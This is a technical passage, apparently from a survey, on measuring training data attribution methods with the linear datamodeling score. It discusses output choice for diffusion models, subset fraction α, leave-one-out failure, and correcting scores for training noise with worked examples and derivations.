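The gradients of the loss and the squared size both contain ∇ε̂, which describes how the prediction ε̂ changes with the network's parameters. The loss gradient multiplies ∇ε̂ by the prediction error, ε̂ − ε, while the squared-size gradient multiplies it by the prediction. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the squared size preserves more of the information in ∇ε̂. To test this, they replaced the multiplier with ηε̂ − (1−η)ε and varied η from 0 to 1. The LDS was lowest at η = 0.5, which corresponds to the loss, and rose towards both ends. Using only the actual noise ε (η = 0) therefore also worked better than using the error.

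This fits the idea that the prediction error is a poor multiplier, but it doesn't explain why, and Zheng and colleagues say they have no satisfactory theory. They did show that a method doesn't always do best with the gradients of the output it has to predict. When they recorded the squared size instead of the loss, every version scored close to zero, including the one that used the gradients of the squared size.

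*Concept-TRAK* (2025) argues more specifically that the random noise makes the gradients of the loss unreliable unless one averages over many draws, while functions such as the squared size give more stable gradients. Zheng and colleagues' results partly support this. In their initial CIFAR-2 experiments on held-out images, D-TRAK's lead over TRAK shrank from 0.14 with 10 timesteps to 0.10 with 1,000. On ArtBench-2, TRAK reached comparable scores with 1,000 timesteps and the best checkpoint from training, though finding that checkpoint takes many evaluations. Noisy gradients thus seem to explain part of D-TRAK's lead, but the remaining gap on CIFAR-2 suggests that they don't explain all of it.

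*Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* also found that its influence functions predicted changes in an image's log-probability, or in a standard lower bound on it, better when they used the gradient of the query image's loss than when they used the gradient of the quantity being predicted.

Later work treats the choice of function as part of a method's design. *Sensitivity Analysis for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes D-TRAK as using the "wrong" output function. It avoids gradients through the network's weights by directly estimating how training images affect the score function, which guides the removal of noise. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) lists the function to differentiate as a design choice, along with the curvature approximation and the gradient compression method.

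The LDS also depends on the choice of parameters. In *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, Li, Le and colleagues (2025) computed D-TRAK scores from separate groups of a diffusion model's parameters and found that the LDS varied widely between groups. A higher LDS for one function is therefore evidence about the combination of that function with the parameters, timesteps and checkpoint used.

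A method can do fairly well without using the model. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2025) scores training images by how closely their patches resemble patches of the query. When the output is the diffusion loss, this method has an LDS of 0.249 on held-out CIFAR-2 images, compared with 0.268 for D-TRAK and 0.114 for TRAK. The D-TRAK and TRAK figures are those Zheng and colleagues reported for 10 timesteps. With 100 timesteps, TRAK almost matches the patch method on CIFAR-2 and beats it on CIFAR-10, by 0.136 to 0.118. Still, similarity between images can account for much of what current methods predict about the diffusion loss.

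### Image quality as the output

Some users want to know which data make an image generator good, rather than which affect a particular image. *SurrogateSHAP* (Lu, Gadgil and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses outputs that describe a whole model, such as the average aesthetic rating of its images, their diversity, or FID, which measures how much the generated images as a group differ from real ones.

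Lu and colleagues score contributors instead of single images. A contributor is one of 20 image classes, 258 artists or 100 fashion brands, depending on the dataset, and each subset is a random selection of contributors. SurrogateSHAP estimates the quality for a subset without retraining, by using the full model to generate images from only those contributors' prompts. It then fits decision trees to many such estimates and calculates each contributor's Shapley value from the trees. For the LDS, Lu and colleagues trained a model on each of 100 subsets, which each contained half the contributors in the main comparison.

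| Method | Inception score (CIFAR-20) | FID (CIFAR-20) | Aesthetic rating (paintings) | Diversity (fashion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.24 | 0.13 | −0.05 | 0.06 |
| D-TRAK | 0.13 | 0.09 | −0.09 | 0.18 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| SurrogateSHAP | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.32 |

The Inception score is higher when images are varied and easy to recognize. SurrogateSHAP's advantage is unsurprising because it measures the relevant quality directly, while TRAK and D-TRAK start from gradients tied to the training of the diffusion model. The low scores suggest that attributions for the diffusion loss are a poor basis for deciding, for instance, how much to pay artists for improving a model's aesthetic rating.

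A whole-model output also gives only one correlation per set of subsets, since there are no queries to average over. With 100 subsets, the small negative values in the table could be due to chance, so they aren't evidence that a method ranks contributors backwards.

### Reinforcement learning

In each round of online reinforcement learning, a model collects training data by acting in an environment and then updates its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions. It collects the next round's data with the updated policy, so removing data from an early round changes both that round's update and the data in later rounds. An evaluation that reused the original later data would miss the change in that data.

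In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) adapt the LDS to this setting by removing subsets of data and recollecting the later data with the changed policy. They used two consecutive training rounds in two simulated walking tasks, Ant and HalfCheetah. For each of 100 random subsets of 4,096 samples, they removed the subset, retrained the model 32 times and recorded the average change in a validation loss. The additive prediction is the sum of the removed samples' scores.

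RL-IF, their attribution method, traces a sample's effect through later updates. The full version, which also traces the effect through later data, had an LDS of 0.192 on Ant and 0.218 on HalfCheetah, compared with 0.055 and 0.138 for TracIn. A simpler version that ignores changes in later data scored almost the same, at 0.191 and 0.218.

Modelling the change in later data barely improved the predictions in these two tasks, but it may matter more in others, such as FrozenLake, a small grid-navigation task. There, Liu and colleagues compared the scores with leave-one-out effects, again recollecting the later data. The full version had a Pearson correlation of 0.69 with these effects and the simpler version 0.46, but the size of the difference is uncertain because the simpler version's standard error was 0.16.

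## Choosing the fraction of data in each subset

Most LDS evaluations use a subset fraction α of 0.5, so each retrained model is trained on half of the data. α determines how much the retrained models differ from the model trained on all the data, and how much their outputs vary from subset to subset. With α = 0.99, the retrained models are close to the full-data model, but so close to each other that training noise can determine which one has the highest output. With α = 0.1, the subsets have little in common, but the models may be much worse than the one the user wants to explain.

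Smaller subsets also take less computation to train on if the number of epochs stays the same. For their CIFAR-10 datamodels, Ilyas and colleagues trained 1.5 million networks at α = 0.1, 750,000 at α = 0.2 and 300,000 at α = 0.5. Each of these collections took about as much computation as training 150,000 networks on the full dataset. They also trained 600,000 networks at α = 0.75, which took three times as much.

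### How much outputs vary between subsets

Suppose that each training example i changes the query's expected output by a fixed amount wᵢ, its influence, whatever else is in the subset. The output for a subset is then a constant plus the sum of its examples' influences. For random subsets of αn examples out of n, the variance of this output is

nα(1 − α)s²,

where s² is the variance of the n influences, calculated with the divisor n − 1.

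To derive this, let Xᵢ be 1 if example i is in the subset and 0 if not. Each Xᵢ equals 1 with probability α, so its variance is α(1 − α). The Xᵢ are not independent, because including one example leaves fewer places for the others. By symmetry, every pair has the same covariance c. The Xᵢ always add up to αn, so the variance of their sum is zero:

nα(1 − α) + n(n − 1)c = 0, which gives c = −α(1 − α)/(n − 1).

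Adding a constant to every influence shifts the output by the same amount for every subset, so it is safe to assume that the influences sum to zero. The variance of the output is

α(1 − α) Σ wᵢ² + c Σ wᵢwⱼ,

where the second sum runs over all ordered pairs of different examples. Because the influences sum to zero, the second sum equals −Σ wᵢ². Substituting c gives α(1 − α) · n/(n − 1) · Σ wᵢ², which is nα(1 − α)s².

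The six scores in the earlier worked example (4, 2, 1, 0, −1 and −3) have s² = 5.9. If they were the true influences, the variance would be 6 × 0.25 × 5.9 = 8.85 for subsets of three examples and 4.92 for subsets of five. The second figure equals the variance of the six scores with divisor 6, because the sum for a subset of five is the full sum minus the one score left out.

The variance is highest at α = 0.5 and changes little nearby, but it falls quickly as α approaches 1:

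| Subset fraction | Variance relative to α = 0.5 | Standard deviation relative to α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.25 or 0.75 | 75% | 87% |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 36% | 60% |
| 0.99 | 4% | 20% |
| 0.999 | 0.4% | 6% |
| Leave-one-out, n = 50,000 | 0.008% | 0.9% |

The formula gives a variance of (1 − 1/n)s² for leave-one-out subsets and ns²/4 for half-size subsets (α = 0.5). For n = 50,000, the variance with half-size subsets is therefore about 12,500 times as large, and the standard deviation is about 112 times as large.

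The ratio is much smaller when the units are large groups of data. The variance at α = 0.5 is only about five times the variance at leave-one-out for the 20 image classes that Lu and colleagues treat as contributors, and about 65 times for their 258 artists.

### Why the peak may not be at one half

The formula assumes that the influences are the same at every α, but an example often matters more in a small training set. A very simple model shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the model's output is the average of the numbers in its training set. In a subset of k examples, each number contributes 1/k of its value, so its influence doubles when the subset is half as large. If the numbers have variance σ² (with divisor n − 1), the variance of the output across subsets is

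(1 − α)σ²/(αn).

The variance keeps rising as the subsets get smaller, rather than peaking at α = 0.5. At α = 0.1, it is nine times as large as at α = 0.5, whereas it would be 36% as large if the influences were fixed.

Training noise can also change with α. A network trained on less data for the same number of epochs makes fewer parameter updates, and its output may vary more from seed to seed. Higher variance between subsets is useful only if the noise doesn't grow as fast, so the best α for detecting the effects of data could be above or below 0.5. To compare two or three values of α, the evaluator can run a pilot experiment that trains models on a few dozen subsets at each value, with several seeds each, and estimate the noise-to-signal ratios.

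### The collapse at leave-one-out

When each subset leaves out only one example, its additive prediction is the sum of all the scores minus the omitted example's score, so the LDS only tests whether a method ranks the omitted examples correctly. With 100 subsets, the method has to rank 100 examples, most of which may have almost no effect on the query. If 200 of 50,000 training images have a sizeable effect, 100 randomly chosen omissions will include none of them about two-thirds of the time.

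Bae and colleagues tested several attribution methods at a range of subset fractions, and the LDS of every method dropped sharply in the leave-one-out case. Their explanation, based partly on others' earlier experiments, is that removing one example usually has a minor effect on a neural network, while a new initialization or batch order can change its output more. Most of the differences between the retrained outputs are then training noise, which an attribution method cannot predict.

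Averaging over seeds reduces the noise too slowly to solve this. Suppose that with half-size subsets and one seed, the noise variance is a tenth of the variance between subsets. If the noise stays the same and the formula holds, the noise variance when leaving out one of 50,000 examples would be 1,250 times the variance between subsets. With 100 seeds per subset, the most Bae and colleagues used for any task, the noise variance would still be 12.5 times the variance between subsets.

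They also eliminated training noise in a linear regression and a logistic regression by computing the exact optimum, both for the attribution scores and for the retrained models. Influence functions had a high LDS at leave-one-out in both cases. Linear models differ from neural networks in other ways too, but the result shows that leave-one-out effects are predictable in at least some models when there is no noise.

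A low LDS at leave-one-out is therefore weak evidence against an attribution method for neural networks. The method may estimate the effects of single examples poorly, or the evaluator may not have measured those effects precisely enough.

One way to reduce the noise is to continue training the finished network without the example, instead of retraining from scratch. Koh and Liang tested influence functions this way. Bae and colleagues object that the measured change may come from the extra training rather than the missing example, especially if the network hadn't converged. A control run that continues for the same number of steps with the example included would help separate the two effects.

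### Do methods keep their ranking?

Bae and colleagues found that the ranking of methods, excluding leave-one-out, was usually similar at different values of α, and that their own method, SOURCE, consistently had the highest LDS. They therefore reported only α = 0.5 for their remaining tasks. In a separate test on linear models stopped after three epochs, before convergence, SOURCE beat influence functions at every α they tried.

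Park and colleagues were concerned that TRAK might be overfitted to the α used in its evaluation. Using pictures of cats and dogs, they computed TRAK scores from networks trained on half the data, then measured the LDS for each query at α = 0.5 and α = 0.75. The two LDS values were highly correlated across queries. The scores were still predictive at α = 0.75, though somewhat less than at α = 0.5.

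The absolute values in this experiment are lower than in the main results because the experiment used one model per subset instead of five, which left more noise in the outputs. The experiment covers only one method on an easy two-class task. It supports the claim that TRAK works at more than one α, but it doesn't show whether TRAK would still outperform other methods.

Lu and colleagues provide a less reassuring case. They calculated the LDS for whole contributors at three subset fractions. The results for the 20 image classes include these:

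| Output and method | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception score, SurrogateSHAP | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Inception score, leave-one-out | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Inception score, TRAK | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| FID, SurrogateSHAP | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| FID, leave-one-out | −0.13 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| FID, TRAK | −0.01 | 0.13 | 0.16 |

At α = 0.75, leave-one-out and GMValuator, a method based on similarity, both had a higher LDS on FID than SurrogateSHAP, although the SurrogateSHAP paper reports that its method was consistently better than the others at α = 0.25 and α = 0.75. GMValuator's LDS on FID was −0.15 at α = 0.25, 0.05 at α = 0.5 and 0.30 at α = 0.75.

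Some of these changes could be due to chance, since each figure is a single correlation over 100 subsets. A gap of 0.1 between two methods isn't strong evidence that one is better. The rise in leave-one-out's FID result from −0.13 to 0.35 is harder to attribute to chance.

A possible reason is that leave-one-out measures the effect of removing one class while the other 19 remain, which may poorly predict what a class adds to a set of five. That can't be the whole explanation, because leave-one-out did best on the Inception score at α = 0.25. The stable rankings that Bae and colleagues found for individual examples may not hold for a few large groups, or for outputs that describe a whole model.

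### Small changes and half-size subsets

Many attribution methods estimate the effect of a small change to the full training set. Influence functions, for instance, estimate the effect of slightly changing one example's weight and extrapolate from that to removing the example completely. An LDS evaluation at α = 0.5 instead removes half of the examples at once.

Even perfect estimates of the leave-one-out effects may therefore be the wrong scores for half-size subsets. An example's empirical influence is more suitable. It is the average output for subsets that include the example minus the average for subsets that don't. Park and colleagues point out that this is approximately the average effect of adding the example to a random subset of the same size.

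If two training images are nearly identical, training on either or both might raise the query's margin by the same amount, say 1. Removing one image from the full training set would then have no effect, because the other is still there. Adding one to a random half of the data (α = 0.5) would raise the margin by 0.5 on average, since the other image is missing half the time. At α = 0.9, the average effect would be 0.1. A score of zero for each image is therefore nearly correct when α is close to 1 but too low at α = 0.5.

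Despite this mismatch, influence functions can do well with half-size subsets, and linear regression shows one reason why. Let xᵢ be the features of example i, and eᵢ the difference between its true value and the prediction of the full-data model. Retraining by least squares on a subset S changes the parameters by exactly

H_S⁻¹ Σ xᵢeᵢ, summed over the examples in S,

where H_S is the sum of xᵢxᵢᵀ over the same examples. Influence functions replace H_S with H, the sum over the full training set. If there are many more examples than parameters, a random half of the data usually has H_S ≈ H/2. The true change is then about twice the predicted change for every subset. The LDS ignores this error because it doesn't depend on the scale of the predictions.

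The approximation gets worse when H_S is not a constant multiple of H, which may happen in a neural network with more parameters than training examples. The gradients may also change when the network is retrained, whereas the xᵢ in linear regression are fixed.

In the experiment without training noise, the LDS of influence functions rose steadily with α. Bae and colleagues attribute the lower scores at small α to the larger approximation error when influence functions predict the effect of removing a large group. For neural networks, raising α brings the prediction task closer to the small changes that influence functions are designed for, but it also makes the effects smaller relative to the training noise.

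### TRAK and half-size training sets

TRAK may have an advantage at α = 0.5 because its attribution ensemble consists of models trained on random halves of the data. The gradients and probabilities in its formula therefore come from the same kind of model as those whose outputs TRAK has to predict. Averaging over these models also brings the scores closer to the empirical influence at α = 0.5. Park and colleagues give this as their reason for using random subsets.

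Strictly speaking, each model in the ensemble can score only the examples it was trained on, because TRAK's formula estimates the effect of removing an example from the model's training data. But Park and colleagues got slightly better results by using every model to update the scores of all training examples.

Bae and colleagues used an ensemble of ten models trained on half the data for TRAK, and averaged the other methods' scores over ten models trained on all of it. On FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, going from one model to ten raised the LDS from 0.08 to 0.26 for TRAK, from 0.30 to 0.45 for influence functions, and from 0.46 to 0.53 for SOURCE.

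TRAK thus gained the most in relative terms, but it's unclear how much of the gain came from the half-size training sets. The single TRAK model was trained on the full data, so switching to ten models also changed the size of the training sets. A fair test would compute each method's scores from both full-data and half-size ensembles and compare them at several values of α.

The stable rankings across α don't settle this question, because Bae and colleagues used a single model for each method in that experiment. TRAK ran without its half-data ensemble, so any advantage from the ensemble would not have appeared.

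There is other evidence that TRAK is useful at values of α besides 0.5. Park and colleagues used TRAK scores from 100 models to choose CIFAR-10 training images whose removal would make networks misclassify a given test image. This worked about as well as datamodels fitted to 50,000 networks. In their CLIP experiment, removing the examples that TRAK ranked highest weakened the match between an image and its caption more than removing those chosen by TracIn or by CLIP similarity. Both tests removed a small part of the dataset, though they removed selected examples rather than random ones.

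### Matching α to the question

A sensible default for a general comparison of attribution methods is α = 0.5. It gives a large variance between subsets with half the compute needed to train on the full data, and it makes the results easier to compare with published scores. If some methods depend more than others on half-size training sets, a second evaluation at α = 0.75 or α = 0.9 is a useful check.

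A higher α is better for studying the effect of removing a small random share of the data. Suppose a company expects 5% of its data to become unavailable. The closest LDS evaluation uses α = 0.95. The formula gives a variance there that is 19% of its value at α = 0.5, so if the noise is unchanged, the evaluator needs about five times as many seeds per subset to keep the same noise-to-signal ratio.

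It also matters which 5% will be missing. If the company is likely to lose all the data from a few websites, the subsets should leave out whole websites. Removing scattered documents instead could be misleading, because other documents from the same site may make up for each missing one.

Choosing α close to 1 is not enough when the user wants to remove the most influential examples. With 50,000 training examples, removing 200 means α = 0.996, but a random set of 200 will contain few of the most influential ones. Suppose that influences are additive and normally distributed with standard deviation s. The sum of 200 random influences has a standard deviation of about 14s, while the 200 largest add up to about 590s more than the average total for 200 examples. Across random halves of the data, the output has a standard deviation of about 112s, so removing the 200 most influential examples would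 change it by about five times that amount.

Targeted removals can therefore have large effects even though they leave α close to 1, and it is best to test them directly. Bae and colleagues did this with 100 test examples that networks trained with five different seeds all classified correctly. For each attribution method and test example, they removed the highest-scoring training examples, retrained with three seeds and checked whether the networks now misclassified the test example on average. With six removal sizes, this takes up to 1,800 retrainings per method, compared with 500 in total for a standard LDS evaluation.

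LDS and the removal test can rank methods differently. When Bae and colleagues averaged scores over ten models, SOURCE had the highest LDS on every task except CIFAR-10. But on CIFAR-10 it was better than the other methods at finding images whose removal changed a prediction. The removal test is more relevant for a user who wants to find the few images behind a particular classification.

Low values of α suit questions about small training sets, such as which tenth of a large collection to train on. Leave-one-out effects in the full collection may be a poor guide here, because an example that is redundant among 50,000 may be valuable among 5,000. Ilyas and colleagues estimated datamodels at several values of α because they found the most useful value depended on the setting.

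The right α for paying contributors depends on what the payment is for. If it should reflect the loss when one contributor withdraws and the rest stay, the relevant test is contributor-level leave-one-out, which is less affected by noise when there are only 20 contributors. If the payment is based on Shapley values, a single α is not a full test, because Shapley values cover sets of all sizes. Reporting results for several values of α, as Lu and colleagues do, is then more informative, particularly when the best method changes with α.

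## Training noise and the highest score a perfect method could get

Even an attribution method that predicted every expected output perfectly would usually get an LDS below 1. The evaluator compares the method's predictions with averages over a few seeds, and these averages still contain some training noise, which no method can predict from the data. The score that a perfect method would get is called the noise ceiling. For CIFAR-10 with the usual five seeds per subset, Vary and colleagues measured a ceiling of about 0.77, so an LDS of 0.5 there is closer to the maximum than it seems.

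### How noise lowers the correlation

Let f(S, ξ) be the query's output after training on subset S with seed ξ. It has two parts:

f(S, ξ) = F(S) + ε(S, ξ),

where F(S) is the expected output for the subset and ε is the training noise, which averages zero over seeds for every subset. Averaging R independent seeds doesn't change F(S), but it divides the variance of the noise by R. If σ_F² is the variance of F across subsets and σ_ε² is the variance of the noise for one seed, the averaged output has variance

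σ_F² + σ_ε²/R.

The noise doesn't change the covariance between the outputs and the additive predictions g(S), because it averages zero whatever the prediction for the subset is. (This requires attribution scores from models with different seeds from the retrained ones.) The Pearson correlation between predictions and averaged outputs is therefore

ρ_R = Cov(g, F) / (σ_g √(σ_F² + σ_ε²/R)),

where σ_g is the standard deviation of the predictions. Without noise, the correlation would be ρ = Cov(g, F)/(σ_g σ_F). Writing λ for the noise-to-signal ratio σ_ε²/σ_F² gives

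ρ_R = ρ / √(1 + λ/R).

A perfect predictor of expected outputs has ρ = 1, so the noise ceiling is 1/√(1 + λ/R). This ceiling does not account for whether a sum of individual scores can predict the expected outputs perfectly.

Statisticians call this effect attenuation, and Charles Spearman described it in 1904. Retraining on more subsets makes the estimate of ρ_R more precise but doesn't remove the attenuation, so ρ_R is still lower than ρ.

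Bae and colleagues used as many seeds per subset as they could: 100 for small regression tasks, 20 for CIFAR-10, 10 for MNIST (handwritten digits) and 5 for language tasks. They noticed that the LDS rose with the number of seeds, especially for TRAK, influence functions and SOURCE. The formula predicts this rise, and a larger one for better methods. With the noise level that Vary and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, going from 5 to 20 seeds would raise the LDS from 0.46 to 0.55 for a method with a noise-free correlation of 0.6, and from 0.08 to 0.09 for a method with a noise-free correlation of 0.1.

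### Measured noise levels

Vary and colleagues measured λ by retraining on each subset with different random seeds. They used 300 subsets with 40 seeds each for CIFAR-10, and 400 subsets with 20 seeds each for BERT on QNLI and GPT-2 on WikiText-2. Each subset contained half the training data. The table shows the median λ over queries and the resulting Pearson noise ceilings.

| Task | Median λ | Ceiling, 1 seed | Ceiling, 5 seeds | Ceiling, 20 seeds | Seeds for a ceiling of 0.95 |
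|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 32 |
| QNLI | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | > 0.99 | 2 |
| WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | > 0.99 | 4 |

On CIFAR-10, the noise from a single training run has more than three times the variance that comes from the choice of subset. One likely reason is that the CIFAR-10 networks start from random parameters, while BERT and GPT-2 start from pretrained checkpoints. CIFAR-10 training also randomly flips, shifts and partly masks images.

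Dividing an observed correlation by the ceiling estimates the correlation without training noise. A correlation of 0.50 on CIFAR-10 with five seeds implies a noise-free correlation of about 0.50/0.77 = 0.65. A method with the same noise-free correlation would score 0.64 on QNLI and 0.63 on WikiText-2, so noise can account for much of the difference in scores between tasks.

These values of λ may not apply to other experiments on the same datasets, because λ also depends on the network, the training settings, the recorded output and the subset fraction α. For example, if the influences and the noise stay the same, raising α from 0.5 to 0.95 would raise the CIFAR-10 λ from 3.43 to about 18 and lower the ceiling with five seeds to 0.47.

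### Converting to Spearman

The derivation uses Pearson correlations, but the standard LDS uses Spearman. The conversion formula introduced earlier, Spearman = (6/π) · arcsin(Pearson/2), follows from assuming a joint normal distribution. Its derivation replaces ranks with percentiles. For a subset S, U is the probability that a random subset has a lower prediction than S, and V is the probability that a random subset has a lower output than S. With very many subsets, the Spearman correlation is 12 times the average of UV, minus 3. The average of UV is the probability that S has a higher prediction than one random subset and a higher output than another, independently drawn one.

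If we scale predictions and outputs to variance 1, their covariance is ρ. The difference between two subsets' predictions then has variance 2, and so does the difference between two subsets' outputs. Only S appears in both differences, so their covariance is ρ and their correlation is ρ/2. For two normal variables with mean zero and correlation r, the probability that both are positive is 1/4 + arcsin(r)/(2π). Setting r = ρ/2, multiplying this probability by 12 and subtracting 3 gives the formula.

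According to this formula, the Spearman correlation is at most about 0.018 below a positive Pearson correlation, and the gap is largest when the Pearson correlation is near 0.6. The five-seed ceiling on CIFAR-10 is 0.77 for Pearson and 0.75 for Spearman. To correct a Spearman score for noise, one converts it to Pearson using 2 sin(π × Spearman/6), divides by the Pearson ceiling and converts back. For example, an LDS of 0.50 with five seeds on CIFAR-10 converts to a Pearson correlation of 0.52. Dividing by 0.77 gives 0.67, which converts back to a Spearman correlation of 0.65.

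A normal distribution is a reasonable guess when thousands of examples each have a small effect, since sums of many small random contributions tend to be roughly normal. It's a poor guess for a query that depends mostly on one near-duplicate in the training set, because the outputs would form two clusters, one for subsets with the near-duplicate and one for subsets without it.

Vary and colleagues tested the formula on 220 combinations. After allowing for the limited number of subsets, the measured Spearman scores, averaged over queries, differed from the formula's predictions by less than 0.006. The largest differences were on WikiText-2.

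Direct tests of normality were less favorable. As more seeds were averaged, the CIFAR-10 data came closer to a normal distribution, but the WikiText-2 data moved further from one, and the QNLI data also continued to deviate. The conversion seems to work well for averages over queries even where its normality assumption is only approximately true, but it could be less accurate for an individual query.

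### Differences between queries

All queries share the same retrained models, but each has its own λ because the choice of subset may strongly affect the output for one query and hardly affect it for another. An evaluator should therefore correct each query's correlation before averaging, or at least be cautious about correcting an average with the median λ.

Suppose two queries have λ = 0.5 and λ = 20, with five seeds per subset. Their ceilings are 0.95 and 0.45. A method with noise-free correlations of 0.8 and 0.2 would score 0.76 and 0.09, for an average of 0.43. The median λ is 10.25, which gives a ceiling of 0.57, and dividing 0.43 by 0.57 gives 0.74. This is higher than the average noise-free correlation of 0.5 because the method does best on the query with little noise.

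Noise can also change the order of two methods when their scores are averaged over queries. For a single query, noise multiplies every method's expected correlation by the same factor, which preserves their order. The factor is smaller for noisier queries, so the ordinary LDS gives those queries less weight and favors methods that do well on the others. For example, a second method with noise-free correlations of 0.2 and 0.9 would have a true average of 0.55, higher than the first method's 0.5, but an observed average of only 0.30.

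### Estimating the ceiling by splitting the seeds

An evaluator who has trained ten seeds per subset can put five in one group and five in the other, average the outputs within each group, and correlate the two averages across subsets for each query. Both averages contain the same F(S) but independent noise, so the expected correlation is

r = σ_F² / (σ_F² + σ_ε²/5) = 1/(1 + λ/5).

This is the square of the ceiling for five seeds. With λ = 3.43, r is 0.59, so the ceiling is its square root, 0.77. The square root is necessary because both averages are noisy, while a perfect predictor would have no noise.

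If there are only R seeds in total, each half has R/2 of them and is noisier than the average that the evaluation will use. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this. If r is the correlation between the halves, the ceiling for all R seeds is

√(2r/(1 + r)).

With four seeds and λ = 3.43, the correlation between the halves is 0.37 and the ceiling is 0.73. For an odd number of seeds, one can compute r, the average correlation between pairs of single seeds, and then λ = 1/r − 1.

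Neuroscientists face the same problem when they test how well a model predicts brain recordings, because a person's response to an image varies each time they see it. Repeated viewings of an image correspond to seeds, and different images to subsets. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz et al., 2026) analyzes the split-half method and a method that estimates the noise from the variance between repetitions. The two gave nearly the same results on real recordings. The paper also mentions the common mistake of treating the correlation between the halves as the highest correlation a model could reach. With r = 0.59, that would put the ceiling at 0.59 instead of 0.77.

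Both methods overestimated the ceiling when the signal was weak and there were few images. The estimated signal variance is sometimes negative by chance, and researchers then set it to zero. They don't correct estimates that are too high, so the average is too high. The same can happen in an LDS evaluation with few subsets and a lot of noise.

Error also arises when the repetitions share noise, which the estimators treat as signal. For example, an evaluator might save compute by counting several checkpoints from one training run as separate seeds. The checkpoints would agree partly because they share an initialization and data order, so the noise would seem smaller than it is and the estimated ceiling would be too high.

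### Correcting the score for noise

Vary and colleagues' algorithm estimates the noise from the variance between seeds and removes it from the correlation. It needs at least two seeds per subset, since with only one there is no way to tell how much of the variation between outputs comes from noise. The evaluator runs it separately for each query. The worked example with six training examples, five subsets and two seeds shows the steps:

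1. For each subset, calculate the mean and the sample variance of the outputs over the seeds. For {a, b, f}, the outputs are 1.6 and 2.2, so the mean is 1.9 and the variance is 0.18.
2. Average these variances over the subsets to estimate σ_ε². The five variances are 0.18, 0.02, 0.18, 0.18 and 0.02, and their average is 0.116.
3. Calculate the variance of the mean outputs across subsets, which is 0.557.
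4. Subtract the noise that remains after averaging: 0.557 − 0.116/2 = 0.499. This is the estimate of σ_F².
5. Divide the covariance between the sums of scores and the mean outputs, 2.07, by the standard deviation of the sums, 3.03, and by √0.499. The result is 0.97.

The ordinary Pearson correlation is 0.91. The estimated λ is 0.116/0.499 = 0.23, which gives a ceiling of 0.95 for two seeds, and 0.91/0.95 is again about 0.97. (Five subsets are far too few for a reliable estimate, but they are enough to show the arithmetic.)

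The algorithm returns zero if the subtraction in step 4 leaves a negative variance or if the additive predictions are all equal. A zero caused by a negative variance means that the evaluator couldn't distinguish the effect of the subsets from noise, so it isn't evidence that the attribution scores are useless. The algorithm also clips the estimate to the range from −1 to 1.

In most of their experiments with noise-corrected scores, Vary and colleagues also kept the corrected variance from falling below a quarter of the observed variance, so that the correction could not more than double a correlation. This safeguard leaves some attenuation uncorrected when λ/R is above 3, as for a query with λ = 8 and two seeds. They combined the noise correction with a correction for the bias from using a limited number of subsets.

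To test the result, they split the retraining seeds into two groups. They estimated the noise-free LDS from a few seeds in one group and compared it with a reference score from the other. As the number of retrained models grew, ordinary scores stopped improving at about the level the attenuation formula predicts, while corrected scores kept getting closer to the reference. On CIFAR-10, correcting two-seed averages left much less bias than averaging 20 seeds without correction.

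The procedure needs a small change if all subsets share the same seeds, as in the GPT-2 experiment. If a seed shifts the output equally on every subset, the shift does not affect the correlation, but it increases the variance between seeds, so the algorithm would overestimate the noise and raise the score too much. Vary and colleagues therefore subtracted each seed's average output over all subsets before estimating the noise.

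### Reproducing five-seed scores with two seeds

A noise-corrected score isn't comparable with published scores that average five seeds without a correction. An evaluator who wants to compare a new method with them can instead estimate what the five-seed score would be. With k seeds per subset, the observed variance contains σ_ε²/k of noise, while the variance for R seeds would contain σ_ε²/R. The estimate therefore subtracts only the difference,

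(1/k − 1/R) σ_ε²,

from the observed variance. For k = 2 and R = 5, this is 0.3σ_ε². In the worked example, it reduces the variance from 0.557 to 0.522 and gives a correlation of 0.94, between the ordinary two-seed value of 0.91 and the noise-free estimate of 0.97. A final step converts it to Spearman.

Vary and colleagues compared this two-seed method with ordinary five-seed averaging by counting how many retrained models each needed for a typical error of about 0.01. Five-seed averaging needed 2.1 to 5.2 times as many, depending on the dataset and attribution method. If both methods needed the same number of subsets, using two seeds instead of five would reduce the number of retrained models by a factor of 2.5, from 500 to 200 in the standard evaluation.

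### Randomness in the attribution scores

Attribution scores also vary from run to run. They depend on the particular model that the researcher trained, and some methods add randomness of their own, such as TRAK's random projections or the sampled labels that EK-FAC uses to estimate curvature. This variation lowers the LDS in the same way as training noise. If c is the variance of one run's additive predictions due to this randomness, divided by the variance of the expected predictions across subsets, then an attribution ensemble with E members has a correlation of about

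ρ / √(1 + c/E),

where ρ is now the correlation for an infinitely large ensemble. Ensembles get higher scores because averaging reduces c/E.

Training noise in the retrained outputs is a flaw in the measurement, so it makes sense to correct for it when judging a method. But someone who calculates attribution scores from a single model gets noisy scores, so the single-model LDS is the right measure of the quality of those scores. The LDS of a large ensemble shows what one could achieve with more compute.

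Vary and colleagues use the formula to forecast the score of a large ensemble from a small one. With K members and a correlation of ρ_K, the forecast for E members is

ρ_K · √((1 + c/K)/(1 + c/E)).

To estimate c, we subtract one member's additive predictions from another's on each subset. The expected predictions cancel, so half the variance of the differences estimates one member's noise variance. With more than two members, we average over all pairs. This step requires no retraining on subsets.

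For example, if two members give a correlation of 0.40 and c is 2, the forecast is 0.52 for ten members and 0.57 for an infinitely large ensemble. In Vary and colleagues' tests, forecasts from two members were within 0.008 of the measured score on CIFAR-10 and QNLI, and within 0.005 on WikiText-2. The exception was TRAK on CIFAR-10 with a single model per member. Its scores varied so much that Vary and colleagues needed five members to estimate c.

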